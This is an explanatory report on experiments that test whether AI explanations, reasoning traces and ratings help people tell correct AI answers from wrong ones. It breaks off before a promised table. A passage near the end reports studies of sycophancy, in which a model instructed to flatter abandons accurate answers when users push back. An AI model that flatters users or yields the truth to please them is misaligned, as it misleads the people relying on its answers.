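# Measuring Whether Explanations Help People Judge AI Decisions

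## What it means for an explanation to help someone judge an AI decision

AI systems often give reasons along with their answers. A program that marks a loan application as risky may list the figures that weighed most against it, and a chatbot that solves a physics problem may show its working. Researchers use "explanation" broadly to mean anything shown with an AI answer to account for it or support it. An AI answer is any prediction, recommendation or solution that a person has to accept or reject. Explanations have several uses, including finding faults in a system and meeting legal duties. This report is about a narrower use, which is helping the person judging an answer tell whether it is right or wrong.

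For a concrete case, take an experiment in which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high school graduates judge AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. One problem was to find the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

from four options. Suppose a participant reads it and picks the reply "I cannot solve this." The next screen shows the AI answer, option A, which is $\pi^2/4 - 2$, usually with an explanation. The participant must now say whether the AI answer is correct, yes or no, and earns 25 cents for a right judgment. Option A is in fact correct. But half of the AI answers in the experiment were wrong, and this participant has no independent way to find out which half this one belongs to.

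### Kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues put each participant in one of five groups, which saw different information. The answer-only group saw only the problem and the AI's answer.

A second group also saw the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its answer. The model was DeepSeek R1, which makes its traces public. For the integral, the trace runs to about a page. It starts with a trick for integrals of this shape, considers whether the trick always holds, derives it again, works through the calculus and ends with some deliberation over how to format the letter A.

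A third group saw a different model's summary of the trace. The summary is much easier to read, but it skips the calculus with a phrase about "performing the necessary calculations," and a sign error in that step would lead to option B. It also makes a mistake that is not in the trace, describing the whole integrand as symmetric when only the numerator is. So an explanation can be wrong in places even when the answer is right.

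The other two groups saw text written after the answer. A one-sided explanation argues only that the answer is correct. Palod and colleagues produced these explanations by giving another model the problem and the AI answer and telling it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the answer. For the integral, the case against lists mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a quantity, but the actual solution contains none of them. Readers who know some calculus can check the solution for these mistakes, but the list may just make other readers doubt a correct answer.

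Highlighted features and similar examples are two kinds of explanation that predate chatbots. Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual form, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) an importance score. One way to get the score is to delete the token and measure how much the output changes. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model might highlight "Rodney," "California" and "USA," but the highlights would not tell the reader that the output depended on the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence. Explanations by similar examples show the reader past cases that resemble the present one, such as earlier loan applicants with similar incomes, along with how those cases turned out.

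*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. It lists both of the older kinds of explanation, highlighted features and similar examples, as having no effect on this, although it cites only two or three studies for each.

Chatbot users may think they are reading a reasoning trace when they are reading something else. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the form in which a user sees it. With the big commercial models, the two differ widely. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the company never releases the raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and with recent models they get no reasoning text unless they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds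 the raw reasoning from developers. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers receive only the final output by default but can switch on summaries. Results from experiments with raw traces therefore may not apply to what most people see.

### Four meanings of quality

Researchers can mean different things by a "good" explanation, including that it satisfies the reader. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defined explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To measure it, they wrote a questionnaire in which respondents rate statements such as that the explanation has sufficient detail or seems complete. One item is about whether the explanation lets the reader judge when to trust the tool and when not to, but a rating on this item is the reader's opinion of their own judgment, and a misled reader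 could sincerely give it the highest score. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that satisfying explanations give people a better understanding of the system, which in turn brings appropriate trust and better performance, and they proposed separate measures for the parts of this chain.

A "good" explanation can also mean a faithful one, which accurately describes what produced the AI's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and point out that an explanation can have either one without the other. For example, if a text generator is trained on explanations that people wrote and then used to explain another model's decisions, its output will probably sound convincing, but nothing ensures that it describes what the other model did.

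The one-sided explanation of the integral is an even clearer case, because the model that wrote it never saw how the other model solved the problem. Yet its derivation is sound, so a reader who can follow the steps has very good reason to accept option A. Conversely, a perfectly faithful account of a wrong calculation helps only readers who can spot the error. Faithfulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for judging a single answer well, though it matters more to someone deciding whether to use the system for the next thousand problems. Researchers can score faithfulness without human readers.

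A third meaning is that the explanation lets the reader predict what the system will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered question. (If the original was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the altered version might specify a sports car.) When participants could also read the model's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth consider the accuracy gain a modest improvement, but in a study of this size, chance could easily produce a gain of two points. The rise in confidence is much harder to attribute to chance.

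Even a large gain would not have shown whether explanations help people judge the model's answers, because the participants' task was to predict those answers, right or wrong. Someone can predict that a model will choose option A without knowing whether A is correct. Prediction does help with judging when the person learns where the system tends to fail.

Finally, an explanation can be good because people make better decisions with it than without it. Sun calls this utility, meaning that it helps users reach a goal such as a more accurate decision, and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. The rest of this report is mainly about better decisions, and covers satisfaction, faithfulness and predictability where they are relevant to those decisions.

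None of the three is a safe substitute. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with planted errors. The most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, won 26% of the votes for overall favourite, against 22% for plain step-by-step reasoning. But participants identified the step with the planted error 95.5% of the time in the plain format and only 57.1% of the time in the planned one. They also wrongly flagged sound reasoning more often in the planned format (19.2% against 7.7%). The difference in popularity was only two votes, so this is weak evidence that people prefer the worse format, but much better evidence that popularity is a poor guide to whether people can find mistakes.

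### Trust, reliance and the task itself

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they trust the system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's answer in one's own decision. The two often go together, but Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. In the *PaperTrail* (2026) experiment, 26 people used an interface that sets out claims and evidence for a language model's answers to scholarly questions. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, by a bit under half a standard deviation, but their reliance on it did not change detectably. The experiment could have missed a small change because it had so few participants. Several of them also did little editing in the time they had, so they had few chances to act on their new doubts.

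What people have to decide also matters. The participant with the integral only has to judge whether the AI answer is correct. In many other experiments, and in most jobs, people must reach their own decision and the AI answer is advice. A doctor who rightly rejects an AI system's diagnosis still needs a diagnosis, and may settle on another wrong one. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other, so the two tasks are nearly the same. With four options, a student can be right to reject A and still not know which of B, C and D is correct.

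The task affects what researchers can measure. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds, so researchers could see what the advice changed. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, most participants gave no answer of their own before judging an answer with a yes or no. Because money depended on that judgment, it was more than a statement of trust, but participants made no further decision based on it.

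### Counting right and wrong judgments

An AI answer is either correct or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below uses invented numbers for one person who judges 100 AI answers.

| | AI answer correct | AI answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Rejected | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The bottom row shows AI accuracy, the share of AI answers that are correct, which is 60%. It is the only number in the table that doesn't depend on who judges the answers.

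Perceived correctness is the share of AI answers that the person judges correct, whether or not those judgments are right. Here it is 64 out of 100.

Two further measures, H and F, cover correct and wrong AI answers separately. H is the share of correct AI answers that the person accepts, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. F is the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Palod and colleagues call H "correct judgment" and F "misjudgment." A person who could always tell correct answers from wrong ones would have an H of 100% and an F of zero.

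Judgment accuracy is the share of AI answers that a person rightly accepts or rightly rejects. A person who rightly accepts 48 of 100 answers and rightly rejects 24 scores 72%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 60%, which is the baseline for judging how much of the 72% is skill.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which here is 16 out of 64, or 25%. It is easy to confuse with F, which divides the same 16 mistakes by the 40 wrong answers and so measures how often this person accepts a wrong answer. The name "false trust" is a little misleading, because the measure counts a reluctant acceptance the same as a confident one.

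To tell whether an explanation helped, researchers need a second table from people in the answer-only condition, who judged comparable answers without the explanation. If H is higher and F is lower with the explanation, people have become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If both are higher, people are accepting more correct answers and more wrong ones, and whether that counts as an improvement can depend on the measure used.

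## Setting up an experiment that isolates the explanation

Comparing people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the AI's answer is informative if the two groups are otherwise alike. To set up this comparison, researchers have to decide who takes part, how often the AI is wrong, which problems to use, what each group sees, how to pay people and when to ask each question, and any of these choices can change the result. The experiment by Palod and colleagues is a good example because they explain most of their choices.

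### Whether participants can check the answer

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Someone who can solve an integral can compare their result with the AI's answer and skip the explanation, so in an experiment full of such people, every kind of explanation would seem to work equally well. People who have never studied calculus wouldn't reveal a difference either, because they couldn't follow any of the explanations. The researchers took exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a dataset called JEE-Bench, and recruited high school graduates through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

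Some participants already knew some of the answers. Before seeing each AI answer, they said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. When people in the answer-only group said they knew the answer, 80.0% of their judgments were right, a higher share than in any group with explanations. When they said they could not solve the problem, only 46.7% were right, compared with 51.2% to 58.9% in the groups with explanations. This fits the idea that explanations matter most to people who cannot check the answer themselves. The figures for people who knew the answer are uncertain, though, because they may rest on few judgments. One of them, 61.5%, could be as few as 8 out of 13.

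Participants working at home could also have pasted the problem into a chatbot, and Palod and colleagues had to assume that they didn't. Few probably did, because widespread cheating would have made the answer-only group much more accurate. That group was right in 53.8% of its judgments overall, barely better than guessing.

### How often the AI is wrong

Each participant judged eight AI answers, four correct and four wrong. Palod and colleagues selected them from real DeepSeek R1 answers to get this even split. If an AI is nearly always right, people who accept every answer are nearly always right too, so any explanation looks helpful. The even split also keeps the task short. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a participant would have to judge 80 answers, on average, to see four wrong ones.

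An even split of correct and incorrect answers makes the scores easy to read, because accepting everything and rejecting everything both give a judgment accuracy of 50%. However, the problems that a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than the ones it gets right, so H and F are measured on different sorts of problem. If people are more suspicious of answers to problems that look hard, F will be lower than H even when nobody has spotted a mistake. Comparisons between groups are safer, because every group faced the same mix of problems.

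### Fixed and sampled problems

Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with correct AI answers and two with wrong ones. The other four differed from person to person and were drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, again two with correct answers and two with wrong ones.

Fixed problems ensure that no group does better because it happened to get easier problems, but they also make the results depend heavily on those few problems. The integral was one of them, and it accounts for a quarter of the judgments behind H. Each of the two fixed problems with wrong answers accounts for a quarter of the judgments behind F. If the two-sided explanation for one of these wrong answers happened to identify the actual mistake, and eight more people in a group of 25 rejected the answer as a result, the group's F would fall by eight points. That is more than the difference between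 the two-sided and answer-only groups.

Sampled problems protect against this because no single problem has much effect on the result, but the result again depends partly on which problems happen to be drawn. Using both sets is a sensible compromise. Reporting results separately for each set would make it more useful, but the main published figures combine them.

### What each group sees

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of the five groups. Nobody saw more than one kind of explanation, so reading two-sided explanations could not make a participant suspicious of one-sided ones.

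Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the behavioral value of an explanation as

$$\Delta = B - B_{\neg E}$$

where $B$ is the average payoff of people's decisions when they have the explanation, and $B_{\neg E}$ is the average when they have everything except the explanation. With random assignment, researchers can treat the difference as the effect of the explanation. If a right judgment is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the average payoff is just judgment accuracy. Two-sided explanations brought this to 60.4%, so their behavioral value here was 6.6 percentage points.

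Comparing two kinds of explanation is harder, because the texts usually differ in more than one way. The one-sided explanations were limited to 250 words, while the two-sided ones could be twice as long because each side had its own 250-word limit. If people judge better with two-sided explanations, the most likely reason is the arguments against the answer, but the extra reading could also have made people slow down. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment, by editing the competing explanations for each claim to about the same length. The answer-only group still has less to read than the others, so some researchers add a group that gets a meaningless explanation.

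It can help to run the group without explanations first. Guo and colleagues recommend this because explanations cannot add much if people already make good use of the information they have. They reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little information beyond what people's judgments already reflected, and they changed accuracy by no more than two points in either direction.

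### Payment

Palod and colleagues paid participants in the exam experiment for correct judgments because they worried that, without a stake in the result, people might accept or reject answers without reading the explanation. Participants got \$3.00 for taking part, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, up to \$2.00 more. They saw the bonus described as a loss, with a warning that a wrong judgment would cost them 25 cents. Accepting a wrong answer cost the same as rejecting a correct one, so the payment gave participants no reason to favor accepting or rejecting.

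A small payment may not be enough to prevent this. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to show why. A person can either accept the AI answer or work out an answer alone. Let $P_{AI}$ be the probability that the AI is right and $P_H$ the probability that the person would be right. A right final answer earns a reward $\gamma$, a wrong one costs a penalty $\beta$, and working it out takes effort worth $\lambda$. Accepting is at least as good as working it out when

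$$P_{AI}\gamma - (1-P_{AI})\beta \;\ge\; P_H\gamma - (1-P_H)\beta - \lambda$$

which simplifies to

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

If the reward is 6 cents, the penalty 4 cents and the effort worth 1 cent, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 80% of the time can then do no better than to accept the answers of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. That person relies on the AI too much by the usual standard, but is acting sensibly given the payment.

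The same reasoning applies to reading an explanation. Suppose that reading a reasoning trace carefully raises the chance of a right judgment from 50% to 60%. At 25 cents per correct judgment, careful reading earns an extra 2.5 cents on average. The basic payment for the exam experiment is 15 cents a minute, so 2.5 cents pays for about ten seconds of reading, but the trace for the integral is a page long. Many people will read it anyway because they are conscientious or curious, but the experiment may still partly measure what people get from skimming.

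Changing how participants are paid can reduce overreliance on the AI, but it can also make their answers less accurate. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's advice, under three payment schemes with the same maximum. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned half of this for a right answer and the other half only if they had also not accepted the advice. A third group could earn a larger bonus of this kind, but only on images where the AI had low confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. When the bonus applied to every image, people pursued it even though this made them less accurate.

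Payment schemes vary a lot in this research. Warren and colleagues, for example, paid everyone a flat £4.50. According to *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a paper on designing payments for such experiments, few studies discuss how incentives might affect their results, and some do not describe their payments.

### The order of the questions

The question about whether participants could solve the problem came before the AI answer. If it had come afterwards, some people would probably have said that they knew the answer all along. Those who did claim to know it had to give their own answer first. (Asking everyone for a decision before the advice shows whose mind the advice changed, but it also makes people think about the problem first.)

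Participants then judged whether the AI answer was correct. After that, they rated their confidence in the judgment, their trust in the system and, in the four groups with explanations, whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This order prevents the ratings for a problem from influencing the judgment of that problem, but they can still influence later judgments. From the second problem on, people with explanations knew they would be asked about the reasoning, which may have made them read it more carefully.

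### Results by group

The table gives H and F, the shares of correct and wrong AI answers that people accepted, for each group.

| Group | H (%) | F (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' table, both the two-sided explanations and the summary led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the summary had a smaller effect. The trace technically did too, but its F is only 0.2 points lower than the answer-only group's. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanations improved both.

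The figures also have some small inconsistencies. If 25 people each judge four correct and four wrong answers, every percentage should be a whole number. The decimals in the answer-only and two-sided rows fit 24 people, so each of those groups is probably missing one person. Elsewhere the paper reports recall, another name for H, and most of those figures differ slightly from the ones here. The largest difference is for the summary, which is 64.6% there and 66.0% here. None of this changes the overall pattern, but differences of a point or so between groups are not meaningful.

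### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

The participants in this experiment mostly could not check the AI's answer unaided, but an explanation may have enabled some of them to do so. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify what the AI recommends.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI says whether there is a way through, and without an explanation the person must either trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a path themselves. The help is incomplete, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is no other way through. A small change to the question can also remove most of the benefit. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, Fok and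 Weld expect a path to one exit to help very little, because the person would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two.

Most explanations in this research are less useful than the path. A program that decides whether a film review is positive might highlight the phrases that counted most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights look reasonable, but the reader has to read the whole review to find out whether it ends by calling the film terrible. The AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices this may reject the answer.

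Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation made checking possible. They looked for complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. All five results with checkable explanations showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The split is clean, but the results were already published when Fok and Weld sorted them, and it is not always obvious which group an explanation belongs in. For example, written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts appear in both.

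Guo and colleagues think that the theory is wrong. They start from an ideal reasoner, who extracts everything there is to know from the case at hand. If an explanation is computed from the case and the AI answer, it cannot tell this reasoner anything new:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here $R$ is the best average payoff anyone could achieve with the information listed, $X$ is the case, $\hat{Y}$ is the AI answer and $Z$ is the explanation. In the integral example, a perfect mathematician can work out which option is right from the problem alone, so they don't need an explanation.

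When explanations help real people, they do so because people miss some of what they could learn from the case on their own. Sometimes the explanation makes the right answer plain, like the path through the maze. It can also lead people to make better use of other information. One example from Guo and colleagues is a statement of the AI's overall accuracy. This can't verify any particular answer, but a doctor who learns that a system is often wrong may examine the patient more carefully and so catch a mistake.

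They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighted words raised people's accuracy by about 10 points and similar examples by about 8, although neither lets people verify that a review is fake. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so the choice of words may have mattered little. Fok and Weld list Lai and Tan's work on this task among the failures. Both accounts can be right, because an explanation can improve people's judgments and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone.

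The word "only" in the original theory is therefore too strong, though being easy to check is still a good sign that an explanation will help. The reply also raises the question of what else participants in an experiment can consult. In the exam experiment, they had only the problem and the explanation, so an explanation that made them doubtful could not lead them to better information.

### When the evidence is a click away

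Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for how certain it was. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got neither. All participants, including those who got no explanation, could click to open the two passages of evidence behind each verdict.

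Most people (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other sites, which only 10% to 28% of people clicked.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. That gap is nearly 38 points, while no group in the exam experiment had a gap much larger than 20. We can't tell whether the evidence explains the difference, because the tasks were very different and every group of fact-checkers had the evidence. Sun, a co-author of the fact-checking experiment, reports that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% of the time when they had not. This doesn't show the effect of the evidence either, because people who already doubted a verdict may have been more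 likely to turn to it.

The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used correct or wrong verdicts, but they reduced how much people read. In the two groups that had an explanation, 55% and 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% in the group without one. An explanation may therefore save people work without making their judgments better or worse, and H and F alone would not show this.

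Letting people check the claims also made it harder to study the explanations. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and found that they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. They then changed the task so that participants had five minutes per claim and chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. This drew attention back to the AI, but refusing its prediction did not necessarily mean calling it wrong, as rejecting an answer did in the exam experiment. A fact-checker who chose more research might have thought the verdict was probably right.

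### The cost of artificial settings

Both experiments recruited members of the public rather than professionals, which is typical. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and nearly half set tasks that had little to do with what the participants knew. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

How much this matters depends on whose decisions the results are meant to inform. High school graduates judging exam answers are a fair stand-in for students who ask a chatbot about their homework, but a poor one for engineers or doctors, who can check much of an answer themselves and have to face the consequences. The answer-only group did best of all when its members said they already knew the answer, which is one reason to doubt that the results would apply to experts.

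An AI that is wrong half the time is also unlike most AI systems in use, since few people would keep using it. The formulas for H and F do not depend on AI accuracy, but people's behaviour might. After dozens of correct answers in a row, a person may stop reading the explanations and accept the next answer regardless, so an explanation that helped people catch mistakes in the experiment could go unread at work.

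Researchers could test this with a more realistic error rate, but they would need many more participants. If half of the answers are wrong, 25 people judging eight answers each give 100 judgments of wrong answers. If 5% are wrong, it would take 250 people to get as many. Five groups of that size would need 1,250 people, about four times the average of 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

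## Ratings of helpfulness and what they record

Experiments that count right and wrong judgments need a lot of participants. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much cheaper, and researchers can do it without knowing which AI answers were correct. Some studies use such ratings to test whether their explanations work. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, people rated their understanding of an AI system and their trust in it higher when the usual visual explanations came with text written by a language model. These ratings don't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

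### Typical questions

Questions about helpfulness can cover different things. The question in the exam experiment was about understanding how the model reached its answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals and rate how much they agreed that the AI had helped them do so. This second question is closer to what matters for a decision, but people can answer it accurately only if they know how well they would have done without the AI.

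Many researchers measure satisfaction by asking people how much they agree with statements like those of Hoffman and colleagues. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), a study of explanations for image classifiers, uses seven statements, including one that the explanations show how accurate the AI is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that people who agree with one such statement tend to agree with the others, but that their answers are only weakly related to how well they can predict the AI's decisions.

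Buçinca and colleagues also asked people whether they understood how the AI had made each recommendation and whether they trusted it to assess food. A rise in trust is hard to interpret on its own. Half of the AI answers in the exam experiment were wrong, so an explanation that made people trust the AI less might have been an improvement.

### What can raise a rating

Fluent writing is pleasant to read whether or not its content is right. Lubos and colleagues found that explanations of recommendations led to more trust and satisfaction when a language model wrote them than when they came from templates. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), which describes the study, attributes this to fluency and richer context. The extra context might help someone choose, but fluency alone would not. Fluency can also mislead people in teaching. *Lecture Board Readability as an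 AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which a fluent instructor made people think they had learned more when they had not. Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations are persuasive partly because developers train language models to produce text that satisfies users.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that people found replies more thoughtful when they took 9 to 20 seconds to appear than when they took 2 seconds.

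People may also expect an answer to come with reasons. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), quote a participant who found an answer without an explanation "too hard to trust." Explanations made participants more likely to submit the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The effect on ratings is less consistent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that confidence rose after explanations but accuracy did not. In the fact-checking experiment, Sun reports almost the same average confidence whether people saw an explanation of the verdict (5.70 out of 7), an explanation of the AI's uncertainty (5.78) or neither (5.78).

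Whether people agree with the AI's decision can affect ratings much more. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 people assessed a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. They first said whether the AI's decision was correct, then saw an explanation made up of pictures showing what the AI had supposedly recognised in the scene, and rated how well the AI had done its job. When the pictures closely matched the scene, the average rating was between 87 and 91 out of 100 if people agreed with the decision, and between 33 and 41 if they disagreed. This difference is reasonable because the instructions let people take the decision into account, but it means the ratings can't be read as scores for the explanation alone.

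Ratings can also fail to reflect a fault in the AI that an explanation reveals. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, ran a similar experiment. In some sets of pictures, every picture had the same background as the scene, a sign that the AI was relying on irrelevant scenery. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Participants still rated these sets 55.0 on average, compared with 53.6 for sets with varied backgrounds, and only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred the varied sets.

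People may mark down an AI system for disagreeing with them even when it is more reliable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same language model different instructions and tested whether it stuck to the truth when a user pushed back. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% without special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and flatter. People who used the accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than users of any other version rated theirs, although the emails they wrote with its feedback were about as good. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), however, ratings of quality fell again once the replies became too fawning. These studies are about conversations, but people could similarly dislike an explanation that criticises an answer they already favour.

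### When ratings and decisions disagree

Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues showed early on that people can prefer the explanation that helps them less. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered 75% of these questions correctly. It explained its answers for half of the photographs by showing four plates it treated as similar, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

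In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer and were right 64% of the time with either explanation. But their ratings favored the AI that showed similar plates. 62% preferred it, and average trust was slightly higher with it (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5).

In the other experiment, people had to make their own decision about the fat content. Of the 102 participants, 65 saw explanations, and most of them now favoured the ingredient lists. The AI that gave lists was the more helpful one according to 68%, and trust in it averaged 3.68, against 3.44 for the AI that showed similar plates. But the decisions pointed the other way:

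| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right (H) | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (F) | 37% | 52% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so the last two rows add up to 100%. The difference in H could easily be due to chance, but the difference in F is large. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

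The two explanations led to about the same overall accuracy because most of the AI's answers were right. If H and F hold for an AI that is right 75% of the time, people make the right decision about 74% of the time with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. A designer who followed the ratings would have lost little overall accuracy but would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes.

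Preferences also depended on how people used the explanations. When 11 people worked through the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. Someone who just wants to answer the question can glance at a plausible list of ingredients and go along with the AI.

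### Explanations with no information

If ratings measure the quality of an explanation, they should at least be lower for empty explanations, which researchers call placebic. *The Drawback of Insight* (2024) gives an example: "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy."

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested empty explanations on 189 people who were learning when to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Participants tried to pick the filing age that would give a person the most money over a lifetime. After each of ten practice cases, they saw the best age. One group saw nothing more. A second group also got an empty explanation that repeated the answer, for instance that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. A third group got an informative explanation, for instance that this person would live a long time and should therefore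 file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

In the test, people who had read informative explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. But the two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI that provided them. On statements specifically about whether the explanations had helped, the group with informative explanations gave higher ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance.

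An earlier chess experiment had a similar result. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people two tactics with puzzles. Some explanations were empty, such as that a move was the most advantageous, and others were informative, such as that it attacked the king and rook at once. People did better in the test after informative explanations than after empty ones, but their satisfaction did not differ detectably. This evidence is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts, mostly to remove people who had not finished or had made many mistakes.

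Shymanski and colleagues had also expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither experiment supported this. In the chess experiment, ratings were if anything lower with explanations, perhaps because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The results suggest that satisfaction is a poor way to tell informative explanations from empty ones, but not that people are happy with any explanation they get. Both experiments tested what people had learned, rather than whether they could judge an AI answer in front of them.

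Satisfaction was more closely related to how well people had done. In the Social Security experiment, those who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice section (the correlation between error and satisfaction was −0.39). Participants saw their errors and earnings after each test case, so they knew how they had done before rating the practice. One of the statements they rated was that the practice had prepared them well, and someone who had just done badly would be unlikely to agree.

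### Helpfulness ratings in the exam experiment

In the exam experiment, participants rated the explanation after making their judgment, without knowing whether that judgment was right. They called one-sided explanations helpful in 83.0% of responses, two-sided ones in 72.4%, summaries in 64.0% and reasoning traces in 56.5%. If they took the question literally, we would expect nearly the reverse order, because only the summaries and traces drew on the model's own working. Participants may have been rating how easily they could follow the text.

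Palod and colleagues also split the judgments by whether the participant had called the explanation helpful. For each part, they report perceived correctness, judgment accuracy and false trust, but not H and F. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, recovers them. Write $P$ for perceived correctness, $A$ for judgment accuracy, $T$ for false trust and $w$ for the share of AI answers that were wrong. People accepted correct answers in a share $P(1-T)$ of all cases and wrong answers in a share $PT$, so they rightly rejected $w - PT$. Judgment accuracy is therefore

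$$A = P(1-T) + (w - PT)$$

Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = A - P(1-2T), \qquad F = \frac{PT}{w}, \qquad H = \frac{P(1-T)}{1-w}.$$

For traces that people called helpful, $P$ was 86.7%, $A$ was 55.8% and $T$ was 43.9%. This makes $w$ about 45%, F about 84% and H about 89%. The published percentages match whole numbers of judgments, and the figures below are calculated from those counts, which makes them slightly more exact. The last column is sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers in general. A d′ of zero means they cannot tell the two apart.

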